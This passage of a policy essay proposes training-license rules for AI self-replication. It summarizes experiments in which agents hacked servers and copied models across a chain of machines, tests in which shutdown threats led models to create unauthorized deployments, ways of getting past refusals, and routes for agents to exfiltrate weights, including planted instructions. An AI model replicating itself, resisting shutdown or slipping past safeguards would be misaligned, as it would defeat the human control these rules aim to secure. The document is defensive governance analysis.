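Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, removed the most obvious gap by requiring the agent to gain access to the target on its own. They tested three releases of Claude Opus, three of GPT and several Qwen models on the same deliberately vulnerable server. The model copied was always a Qwen model. The table gives working copies as a share of all runs and of the runs in which the model did not refuse.

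| Model | Released | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 16% of 37 | 14% of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72.5% of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 | 0% of 85 | 0% of 127 |
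| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

The milestone results for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 showed that Claude models were closer to replicating reliably than the final scores suggested. Opus 4.5 got administrator rights on the server in every run it did not refuse, and in 26 of 37 runs it started the software that runs the copied model. In 20 of those 26 runs it failed at the last step because the copy did not answer. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded at that step in 29 of 34 runs, which accounts for most of the difference between the two models. A license should therefore require companies to report every milestone, since a model that fails only at the last one may be a single release away from success.

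Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, with one prompt, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, which then made a copy on a server in Finland, which in turn made one on a server in India. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. The test shows that a chain of that length is possible, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

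A controlled version of the experiment with Qwen3.5-122B gives better evidence of the success rate. The researchers saved each successful copy and started many runs from it. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Multiplying these rates gives an agent about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three hops with one attempt at each.

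Outside a test, an agent could try to replicate more than once. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an agent from one machine into an isolated virtual network of varied computers. They scored it on finding a weakness, gaining administrator access and launching an independent copy. Individual attempts often failed, but the worm still spread because its copies kept retrying difficult targets until one succeeded.

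A population of copies holds steady if each copy makes, on average, one more before someone shuts it down. At the second hop's 9% success rate, that takes about eleven attempts. Each attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy would have to survive for roughly five and a half to eleven hours and find enough vulnerable servers to try. Even a low success rate could therefore be enough for sustained spread on an unmonitored network. The regulator should ask for both the success rate of a single attempt and the time it takes, because neither alone is enough to estimate growth.

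### From part scores to a score for the chain

A company might prefer to test only the individual steps of replication, because those tests are cheaper to run and easier to contain. The regulator would then have to estimate from the results how likely the model is to complete the whole process. Suppose that replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Modest progress on each step can make that chance jump suddenly. If the model improves to 95% per step, its chance of completing all four doubles to about 81%.

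The steps may not be independent. A model that is good at configuring software will tend to do well at several of them, and an early mistake may cause problems in later steps. If the regulator knows only that each step succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of completing the whole chain could be anywhere from 20%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 80%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. The 41% figure is a reasonable guess, but the regulator cannot confirm it from the scores for individual steps alone.

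Part tests can also leave out a step. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the agent built on Qwen3.5-122B had to break in and then start a second agent to do the copying. It got administrator rights in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. More runs failed at this handover than at any other step, yet a list of skills such as hacking, file transfer and installation would probably not have included it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) similarly reports that small models can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them.

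Some evidence suggests that part scores can still predict how models behave in longer tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models on 29 short tasks. They combined the results into three scores, for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied these together. They then compared the product with how often, in 400 simulated cases, each model completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The correlation across models was high, at 0.84. Across individual scenarios, it fell to 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation.

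This study did not focus on replication, and the researchers built the scenarios from the same elements they had measured in the short tasks, which probably improved the prediction. A regulator can also use a correlation to judge which of two models is riskier, but not how likely either is to succeed. A license could likewise use scores on the parts to rank checkpoints and decide which need the full test, but multiplying those scores should not replace a test of the whole chain.

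### How to treat refusals

GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of its 82 runs and made 12 working copies in the other 36. Its success rate is therefore 15% of all runs, or 33% if refusals are excluded. Qwen3.6-27B was nearly twice as successful as GPT-5.4 across all runs, but the two were level when the researchers left refusals out.

A license condition based on capability should use the figure that excludes refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Refusal rates also vary within a single model. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third. Air and colleagues found that they could often avoid refusals by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. If refusals counted as failures, a company could also lower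 its score by training the model to refuse anything that resembled the test, without making the model any less capable.

The figure without refusals also has a weakness, because it covers only the runs that the model accepted, and these may differ from the rest. Air and colleagues presented the task in seven ways, so a model may have accepted mostly the versions it performs best on, or mostly those it performs worst on. The cleanest solution is to test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. Where no such version exists, the license could require a minimum number of runs without a refusal. If a model refused every run, the test would then count as incomplete rather than as a pass.

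The share of all runs is still worth reporting because it describes the product customers get, and so gives some indication of how easily one of them could use it to start a worm. But it measures the safeguards, which a company can add or remove without another training run.

Refusals are also harder to count than one would think from the figures. Black and colleagues saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, skip the parts that seemed ethically dubious, or stop after noticing that the environment was a simulation. A simple scoring program would record all of these as failures, making the model look less capable than it is. Ordinary limits on a run can have the same effect. When agents in the Palisade experiments accepted the task but failed after the handover, it was usually because the model's working memory filled up or a file transfer timed out. Someone therefore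 has to read the records of failed runs and classify them by a published rule, and the company should not do this alone.

### Tests that do not ask the agent to copy itself

The tests described so far measure whether a model can copy itself, but an experiment by Shanghai AI Laboratory, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tried to measure how inclined models are to do so. The agent had to keep an online service running on a cluster of machines as demand rose, and its instructions did not mention replication. Larger models within the same family copied themselves more readily, while models that reasoned at length before acting tended to do so less. Some models stopped copying themselves when resources were scarce, but a threat of shutdown could make them resume, even in tests where the instructions prohibited it.

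The updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tested that threat in a new experiment on 21 model versions. An automated process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service, and the agent had instructions to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service available. Nearly all of the models noticed the problem, and most started new instances, but the process kept removing those inside the original deployment. The agent could escape it only by creating a separate deployment, which 14 of the 21 models never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created one in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%.

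It is unclear how a regulator should interpret these numbers. The agent's job was to keep the service running, and creating a new deployment was the correct solution, one an engineer might well have chosen. A high score therefore partly measures competence at the assigned task, and a model may score low because it did not think of the solution. The new copies also stayed on a cluster that the researchers controlled. For a model such as Claude, whose weights remain on its developer's servers, a new instance would not count as self-replication by the standard of Pan and colleagues. The waste may be more worrying, since Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three instances in 80% of its runs but created a working escape in only 20%.

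*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) extends this approach to more than 20 agents and combines several measures into one risk score. Its main result, as Air and colleagues summarize it, is that over half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. They also note that UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The two findings probably differ so much because they cover different behaviors. Starting another instance on a cluster the agent has been told to manage is a much smaller step than setting up a copy somewhere it has no permission to use.

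Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, try to standardize the definitions. Their benchmark gives a model a level for its ability to replicate, a level for its ability to persist, and an overall score. A regulator might find the levels useful for writing rules. The overall score is less suitable, because neither a company nor a court could tell from it what the model had done wrong.

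Until testers agree on what counts as an unauthorized copy, a license could include propensity tests but should not make continued training depend on the results. A copy would clearly be a violation if the agent made it outside the machines it had permission to use, or despite an explicit prohibition. Even one such copy would justify an investigation. Finding no violations would be much weaker evidence of the agent's propensity, because propensity is difficult to test.

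### What a laboratory result can predict

Replication is easier to measure than most things a regulator might want to know about a model, because a program can check whether a copy answers a request. Air and colleagues published their software, prompts and records, so another laboratory can repeat their experiments on the same targets. If a company and a regulator agree on the test harness, the number of runs and how to treat refusals, they should get similar results for the same checkpoint.

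It is much harder to predict from such a result what would happen on a real network. The score in the Palisade experiments is too high because the servers were undefended, the prompt gave the agent its target's address, and the passwords it needed were stored where real applications rarely keep them. The experiments also did not test finding suitable servers on the internet, which would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

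Other features make the score too low. The researchers did not fine-tune any model for the task or adapt the harness to it, and each run was a single attempt. There is no agreed way to convert a laboratory score into a probability of escape, and the errors in the two directions may not cancel out.

Any forecast also goes out of date quickly. In 2025 UK AISI tested models on a simulated network where an attack required a long series of steps, and most models got little further than the first stage. UK AISI has since reported that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete without help doubles every few months, and that the pace has increased. A result from the start of a long training run may therefore be a poor predictor of what the model can do at the end, which is the main reason to test at several checkpoints.

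The tests will need to become harder. Opus 4.6 already succeeds in 81% of the runs it accepts, which leaves little room to distinguish it from a stronger model. Regulators could add defenses one at a time and report the success rate at each level, as RepliBench already does for moving weights. Black and colleagues propose whole-chain tests in realistic security environments as future work and point to ControlArena, a UK AISI project that simulates the inside of an AI laboratory.

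Tests of self-exfiltration could become realistic sooner than tests of spread across the internet, because a company can replicate the systems that hold its own weights, but nobody can faithfully model every network an escaped agent might reach. In the replica, the company can substitute a worthless file of the same size for the weights and see whether the model can get it out. The result would apply to the defenses the company is supposed to maintain under the license, and the company could repeat the test whenever it changed them.

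## Capability thresholds that would stop training

A replication score affects a training run only if a rule attaches a consequence to it. The rule must set a threshold score and specify what the company has to do on reaching it and what would allow training to resume. The threshold needs a safety margin below the level of ability that the regulator fears, because a model keeps improving between tests.

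Anthropic (2023) included a rule with all these parts in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, and made early signs of autonomous replication one of the triggers. The company has since removed that trigger, but a regulator could still turn most of the 2023 version into a license condition.

### A stopping rule from 2023

The threshold was a score on a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic gave five examples, including exploiting a flaw in a web service and writing a worm that spreads to almost undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks, which in practice meant three of the five. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in an average of one in ten attempts at each task would reach the threshold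 in about 77% of evaluations, and one that succeeds in one in twenty would reach it in about 32%. Anthropic set the threshold this low because it expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate.

Passing these tasks did not amount to replication, since the worm in the example ran on requests to Anthropic's own API. Anthropic wanted a warning well before a model could survive on its own, and it provisionally assigned real-world replication to a higher level it had not yet defined.

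Anthropic set its safety margin as a multiple of effective compute, which measures the computing power used to train a model and adjusts for better training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed for tests that would raise an alarm when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of ability it was worried about. A model that scored just below the alarm would have four times as much effective compute by the next test. It may then be well past the alarm, but it would still need about 50% more to reach the dangerous level. Training could continue within that gap while the testers finished their work.

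The calculation works only if the dangerous level is six times the level that triggers the alarm, which is hard to establish. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024. According to the changelog in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. The company also lengthened the interval for retesting models after improvements in fine-tuning and tools from three months to six, because frequent tests had left its staff too little time to improve them.

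Later results show that a margin can disappear between one model release and the next. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 would not have triggered an alarm set at a 20% success rate, but Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time. An alarm tied to an earlier step, such as starting the copied model's software, would have given more warning. A company that tests several checkpoints within one training run should see smaller jumps than those between releases.

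If a model reached the threshold and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic could activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the threshold proved too cautious, the company could write new tests and resume. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. For a model already past that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

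The rule's main weakness was that Anthropic administered it alone. The company that would lose money from a pause also decided whether the warning had been too cautious, and it could amend the policy with its board's approval.

### What reactor licensing adds

A reactor operator has less freedom under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*. When it applies for a license, it proposes limits for its plant, derives them from a safety analysis and summarizes the reasons for them, but the limits bind it once they are in the license. If it breaches a limiting condition, which sets the minimum level of working equipment, it must shut down the reactor or take a remedy that the license already permits.

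Deadlines make these duties enforceable. Under one set of reactor specifications in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an operator who cannot meet a limiting condition has eight hours to reach hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. The operator then has 30 more hours to reach cold shutdown, unless a permitted repair is completed first. According to an NRC letter, the conditions generally require every backup component of a safety system to be working, and losing one triggers a time limit. An AI license could treat safeguards the same way. If one of two independent monitoring systems failed, the company might have a day to repair it, and if both failed, training would stop at once.

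If a reactor's automatic protective device does not work as required, the operator must respond, shutting the reactor down if necessary. The equivalent device for a training run could be a program that suspends the run when a scheduled replication test is missing or incomplete. Without such a program, a company could postpone a bad result by testing late.

Pausing training leaves the model as capable as before, with its weights still on the company's machines, whereas shutting down a reactor can bring its temperature and pressure back within limits. Before a license could let training resume, the company would therefore have to strengthen its safeguards, show that the test had overstated the model's ability, or return to an earlier checkpoint and train differently. Teaching the model to refuse would not be enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy assumed that fine-tuning could almost certainly undo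 such training for less than 1% of the model's original training cost.

### How companies dropped replication as a trigger

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic demoted replication from a trigger to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category. The companies' documents confirm this, although Anthropic's 2024 change went further than "checkpoint" suggests. The checkpoint in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, and replication appears beside it only as an example of another capability that may deserve similar attention. The ability to replicate therefore no longer had any automatic consequence. A model that reached the checkpoint would face more tests, and Anthropic aimed to have its stronger security standard in place, or nearly so,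 by then.

Anthropic said it had adopted the replication trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that the ability level it first chose did not require the stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critique on LessWrong, objected that the company had not explained its reasoning. The objection is partly fair, since the changelog gives Anthropic's conclusion but no evidence for it.

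Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, points out that the 2023 policy used a 50% score on the five tasks both as a warning and as the definition of the dangerous level. A later Anthropic report called that score a "yellow line", meaning an early warning. A license needs separate numbers for the warning and the limit, because a company should prepare when it reaches the first and stop when it reaches the second.

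Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research, but none for replication. Version 3.4, which followed in July 2026, has none for replication either. Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite was that if a single developer pauses, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It now promises to delay development only when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

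This argument is much weaker against a license, which would bind every developer in the country at once. Anthropic itself writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. The argument still applies to foreign competitors.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication as a research category, meaning an area that could pose a risk of severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to developing threat models and better tests for these areas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

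Replication easily meets some of these criteria, because testers can measure it and an escape would be very hard to reverse. Severity is more debatable, because the harm depends on what the copies do. AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, particularly against replication. His argument is a strong one for a training license, since the regulator would lose control of the copies whatever they did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses the problem by defining loss of control to include being unable to shut a model down, which would cover an escaped copy.

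OpenAI's stopping rules apply only to dangers it classes as tracked. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards against the danger itself during development.

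Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for replication either. METR describes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework as having thresholds for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A self-directed escape would probably fall under misalignment. Of the twelve company policies METR compared in December 2025, eight had conditions for halting development, but only the policy from Magic, which builds coding models, listed autonomous replication among the threats it covered.

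### The Shanghai zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory treats self-replication as a separate category. Its 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, sorts models into three zones separated by two lines. The yellow line is an early warning based on a concrete scenario that could lead to serious harm, and the red line marks an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable.

A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone, it needs stronger protective measures and a controlled release. In the red zone, the developer must suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has reduced the risk adequately. A developer could comply with that wording by withholding a model from sale while continuing to train it, so a training license would have to remove the ambiguity.

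The Shanghai laboratory put no model in the red zone for any of the risks it assessed. For self-replication and strategic deception, it rated most models green and several reasoning models yellow. Yet the first Fudan study had earlier reported that systems built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two families the Shanghai laboratory also tested, had passed the red line for self-replication. The two groups defined the red line differently. The Fudan researchers considered it crossed if a system could copy itself without help, while the Shanghai method also considers where a model runs and where the threat comes from. A company could therefore cite whichever interpretation suited it unless the license defined the red zone by a specific test.

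### How many runs a threshold requires

Testers estimate a model's true success rate from a limited number of runs. GPT-5, for example, made no working copies in the 47 runs it did not refuse. The 95% Wilson interval for that result, a standard estimate of the range of true rates compatible with it, runs from zero to about 7.6%. When there are no successes, the upper end of the interval is z²/(n + z²), where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. After ten runs without a success, the upper end would be about 28%.

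To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, a company needs at least 299 runs with no successes. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The Wilson interval would require 381 such runs, so a license has to specify the formula as well as the confidence level.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Even at roughly $1,000 per attempt, the most Anthropic budgeted for its tasks in 2023, 299 runs would cost about $300,000, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

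A rule that allows no successes often fails models that are safely below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a success. The regulator could instead allow one success in 473 runs, which gives the same assurance that the rate is below 1% and raises that model's chance of passing to about 32%. Allowing more successes over a larger number of runs would raise it further.

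High scores are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which gives an estimated success rate of roughly 65% to 90%, clearly above a threshold of 50%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36, for an estimated rate of about 20% to 50%, which is too wide a range to show whether it exceeds a threshold of 25%.

Given this uncertainty, the license has to specify whether the company must show that its model is below the threshold or the regulator must show that it is above. GPT-5.4 would count as over the threshold under the first rule but not the second. In 2024, Anthropic accepted the burden of proof by promising to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was far enough below. A license should also put the burden on the company, because the company can always reduce the uncertainty by running more tests.

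Small samples can also exaggerate the difference between two versions of a model. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, made four in 31, or 13%. The ability may not be new, because 25 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 13% for the older model. The intermediate steps are better evidence of progress. The older model gained administrator rights on the target in 36% of its runs and the newer one in 81%.

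These calculations account only for random variation between runs. If the harness has a fault, or the testers have not found a prompt that brings out the model's ability, the same error affects all 299 runs and the confidence level is misleading.

### Which result should count

The simplest threshold is a single run in which the model completes the whole chain, from breaking into a server to running a working copy of itself. This is easy to verify, but companies that test more thoroughly are more likely to reach the threshold. A model with a 1% chance of success per run has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and about a 95% chance in 299 runs. The license would have to fix the number of runs, or companies would do as few as possible. One success against an undefended server is also weak evidence that a model could spread across real networks.

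A threshold based on success rate is less sensitive to the number of runs, but someone has to choose the rate. One way is to work backward from how long a copy would survive. The dangerous rate, above which copies multiply, is roughly one divided by the number of attempts a copy gets before someone shuts it down. Suppose each attempt takes an hour. If defenders take ten days to shut down a copy, it gets 240 attempts, and the dangerous rate is about 0.4%. If they take four hours, the rate is 25%.

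This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes a steady supply of vulnerable servers with the right processors. A single figure is also hard to defend because the same model could spread through a poorly monitored network but die out in a well-monitored one.

Testing models against defended targets would better reflect the real danger. The license could require a halt when a model overcomes web application firewalls, rate limits, intrusion detection and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. Few people would call that halt premature, but it could easily come too late, because a model that passes such a test may already be able to do what the license is supposed to prevent. The regulator would therefore need an easier test as a warning. It would also have to keep updating the defenses, which would make results harder to compare from year to year.

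The remaining option is to stop training when a model can replicate and the company cannot show that its safeguards would contain it. A careful developer could then continue with a model whose score would halt a careless one, so companies would have a reason to build safeguards before they needed them. This is the best of the four thresholds for models that stay on their developer's servers, but judging whether safeguards would contain a model is harder than checking whether a copy answers a request. The threshold is also of little use for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because the company's safeguards would not cover copies that other people run.

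### Models on sale that already pass

Every model that completed the chain in Air and colleagues' experiments was publicly available. Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in a third of the runs it accepted, needs only one data-center processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A license that stopped training at the first success against an undefended server would probably stop every new frontier model, because each is likely to be at least as capable as those already on sale. The older models would remain available. A legislature that wants to halt all frontier training, as some people do, should say so in the law rather than leave it to the details of a test.

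This is a good objection to a strict rule with a low threshold, but a much weaker one to a rule that requires safeguards at the threshold and a halt only if they fail. Anthropic's early policies worked this way. Under the 2024 version, a company executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve temporary measures that gave the same protection as the required standard. If even those measures could not adequately protect a model's weights, the company would delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

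A gradual rule may never bring training to a halt. A company can keep asking for more time, and because a halt leaves expensive hardware idle, it has a strong incentive to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic stopped treating replication as an automatic trigger about a year after adopting it. Even if its reasons were good, a regulator would face similar pressure to move a threshold as models approached it. A license could limit this risk by fixing the thresholds before a run begins, letting only the regulator change them, and requiring it to publish its reasons.

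It should also include a level at which training stops whatever the company says about its safeguards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A license with the same requirement would always have a limit ahead of the current models. The levels could look like this:

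| Result at a checkpoint | What the company must do | When training may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies itself to a machine it already has access to | Test the whole chain at this and every later checkpoint | Immediately |
| The model completes the whole chain against undefended servers | Show by a fixed deadline that its safeguards meet the license | Until the deadline, and afterward only if they do |
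| The model completes the chain against defended servers, or gets a dummy weight file out of a replica of the company's systems | Stop training and lock down the weights | When the regulator authorizes it |

The table does not set pass marks. For the second level, a single verified success in a fixed number of test runs would be reasonable, because it would trigger only a duty to prove safeguards and a false alarm would do relatively little harm. At the third level, a false alarm would stop an expensive training run, so the regulator should have an outside team confirm the result. Training should remain paused while that team works, since a repeat test takes days and an escape might be impossible to reverse.

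## Security levels for model weights

Whether a company's safeguards would contain its model depends largely on how hard the weights are to take. The usual measure is a five-level scale from RAND (2024), a US research organization. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The scale defines each level by the attacker its defenses should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

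| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try any target they come across | Access controls, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, penetration tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | A few central copies, restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defense |
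| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, a hardware cap on output, encryption during use, exfiltration drills, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

Independent layers are defenses that should each hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for several because a well-funded state may know of many software flaws that no vendor has found, and one flaw can defeat a layer. From SL4 upward, the company also has to build its most critical protections into hardware, because RAND doesn't consider software reliable enough for them at those levels. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

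### What has happened since 2024

The most detailed work on SL5 since then is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They wrote it for a nonprofit task force whose members include security engineers from frontier developers. The standard is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

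The draft keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small networks that each occupy a single facility. The enclaves sit inside a larger company network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues leave some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents.

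Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND scale, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. This is a problem for any rule that cites RAND's 2024 levels, because the measures RAND thought sufficient against criminals may stop working as criminals get better tools.

Developers have disclosed little about which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that the companies' levels were not public and that he could only estimate them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party approval for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. These controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, which puts them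 closest to SL3. But they follow Anthropic's own standard, and a company's description of its controls is much weaker evidence than an audit. Anthropic also reserved the right to change the controls, or to turn them off after reassessing a model.

An auditor would have trouble certifying one of RAND's security levels, because RAND meant its benchmarks as a guide for security teams and wrote that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A regulator would have to turn them into requirements.

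### An agent is already inside

RAND's scale is about theft, and the insiders it covers are people. An AI agent working for its developer starts with access that an outside thief would have to obtain.

An AI agent working inside a company does not automatically have access to the model's weights. A language model takes in and produces text, and it cannot read the file it runs from. A separate program, the harness, carries out its commands, so what the agent can reach depends on the machine that runs those commands and the credentials stored there. An agent that does research for the company may be able to start training jobs, read shared storage and submit code. If it also writes or reviews the software that guards the weights, it could leave a flaw there to use later.

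Many of RAND's measures against insiders would do nothing to stop a model from exfiltrating itself. Background checks, the threat of prosecution and the vigilance of coworkers only affect people. Coworkers noticed something worrying in almost 40% of the cases in which employees were convicted of taking data. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, and at most 20 copy the weights. These limits apply to people, so they would not restrict a thousand agents working under one employee's credentials.

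Other defenses work about equally well against an agent and a thief. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider and expect most defenses against states to help against them, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to models. Unlike a human insider, an agent cannot carry a drive out of the building unless it persuades someone to do it, so it will nearly always have to use the network. Limits on the network therefore do a great deal to prevent self-exfiltration, while the shielded walls that SL5 requires against electronic eavesdropping do little.

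An outsider could combine theft with self-exfiltration by planting instructions in data that the agent reads, so that the agent steals the weights for them. A license that dealt with the two threats separately could miss this case.

### Four conditions against self-exfiltration

The most direct condition would bar every agent from accessing its own weights or those of any other model the license covers. The agent's commands would run on separate machines, and the servers holding the weights would accept and return text. Thiergart and colleagues propose something similar for automated research. Experiments that models design and run would take place outside the enclaves, and nobody could write and run code interactively inside them.

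This separation is hard to maintain when agents write the code that trains the next model, because that code has to run where the weights are. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight, which looks harmless but lets someone who can run it often enough extract the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues add that current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorized operations into one that leaks data. A person should therefore review all agent-written code before it runs near the weights, and consider what it could reveal over many runs.

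The second condition requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. RAND already asks for approval by several people, including a senior executive, and for a fixed number of copies. To cover agents, the license would have to require both approvals to come from humans, using physical keys that no software can operate. RAND's SL4 also requires a delay, for example 24 hours, before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so other staff have time to object. The delay is even more useful against agents, which could write, submit and approve a change within minutes.

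Encryption is the third condition, and it has to cover the weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but the processor needs the unencrypted numbers to compute. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, which holds the key and runs only approved code. An agent that gained administrator rights on the server would find only encrypted data. RAND considered the technology unready for production in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips relying on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. Vendors also don't promise to stop physical attacks, though that matters more against spies than against agents.

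The last condition caps the amount of data that can leave the protected network (egress). It is valuable because it can work even when the other three have failed.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to comply with the EU's AI Act, already contains some of these measures. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to treat their own models as possible insider threats and guard against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage". The measure it lists for self-exfiltration is sandboxing the model, for example with a virtual machine or isolated code execution.

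Several of the general security measures for signatories would also help prevent self-exfiltration. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, with alerts if someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage. They must encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They must also harden the software that can access the weights, for example by limiting its output rate.

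The Code is less demanding than the four conditions above. It gives no figure for the output limit and does not require two people to approve a copy. It restricts access to "required software and persons", but a company could argue that its research agents are required software. Each company also chooses which attackers to defend against and may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code requires outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate.

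Its security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A training license could sensibly copy this exemption for early checkpoints, since an attacker would gain little by stealing them. The company would need its defenses in place before the model became more capable than any public model, and the capability forecasts in its license application would help the regulator judge when that would happen.

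### How long the weights would take to leave

An egress cap works because model weights are large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, nobody can steal more than that, whatever method they use.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower rate gives the company a realistic chance to notice the transfer. If detection took ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median for intrusions, about 11% of the file would have been sent.

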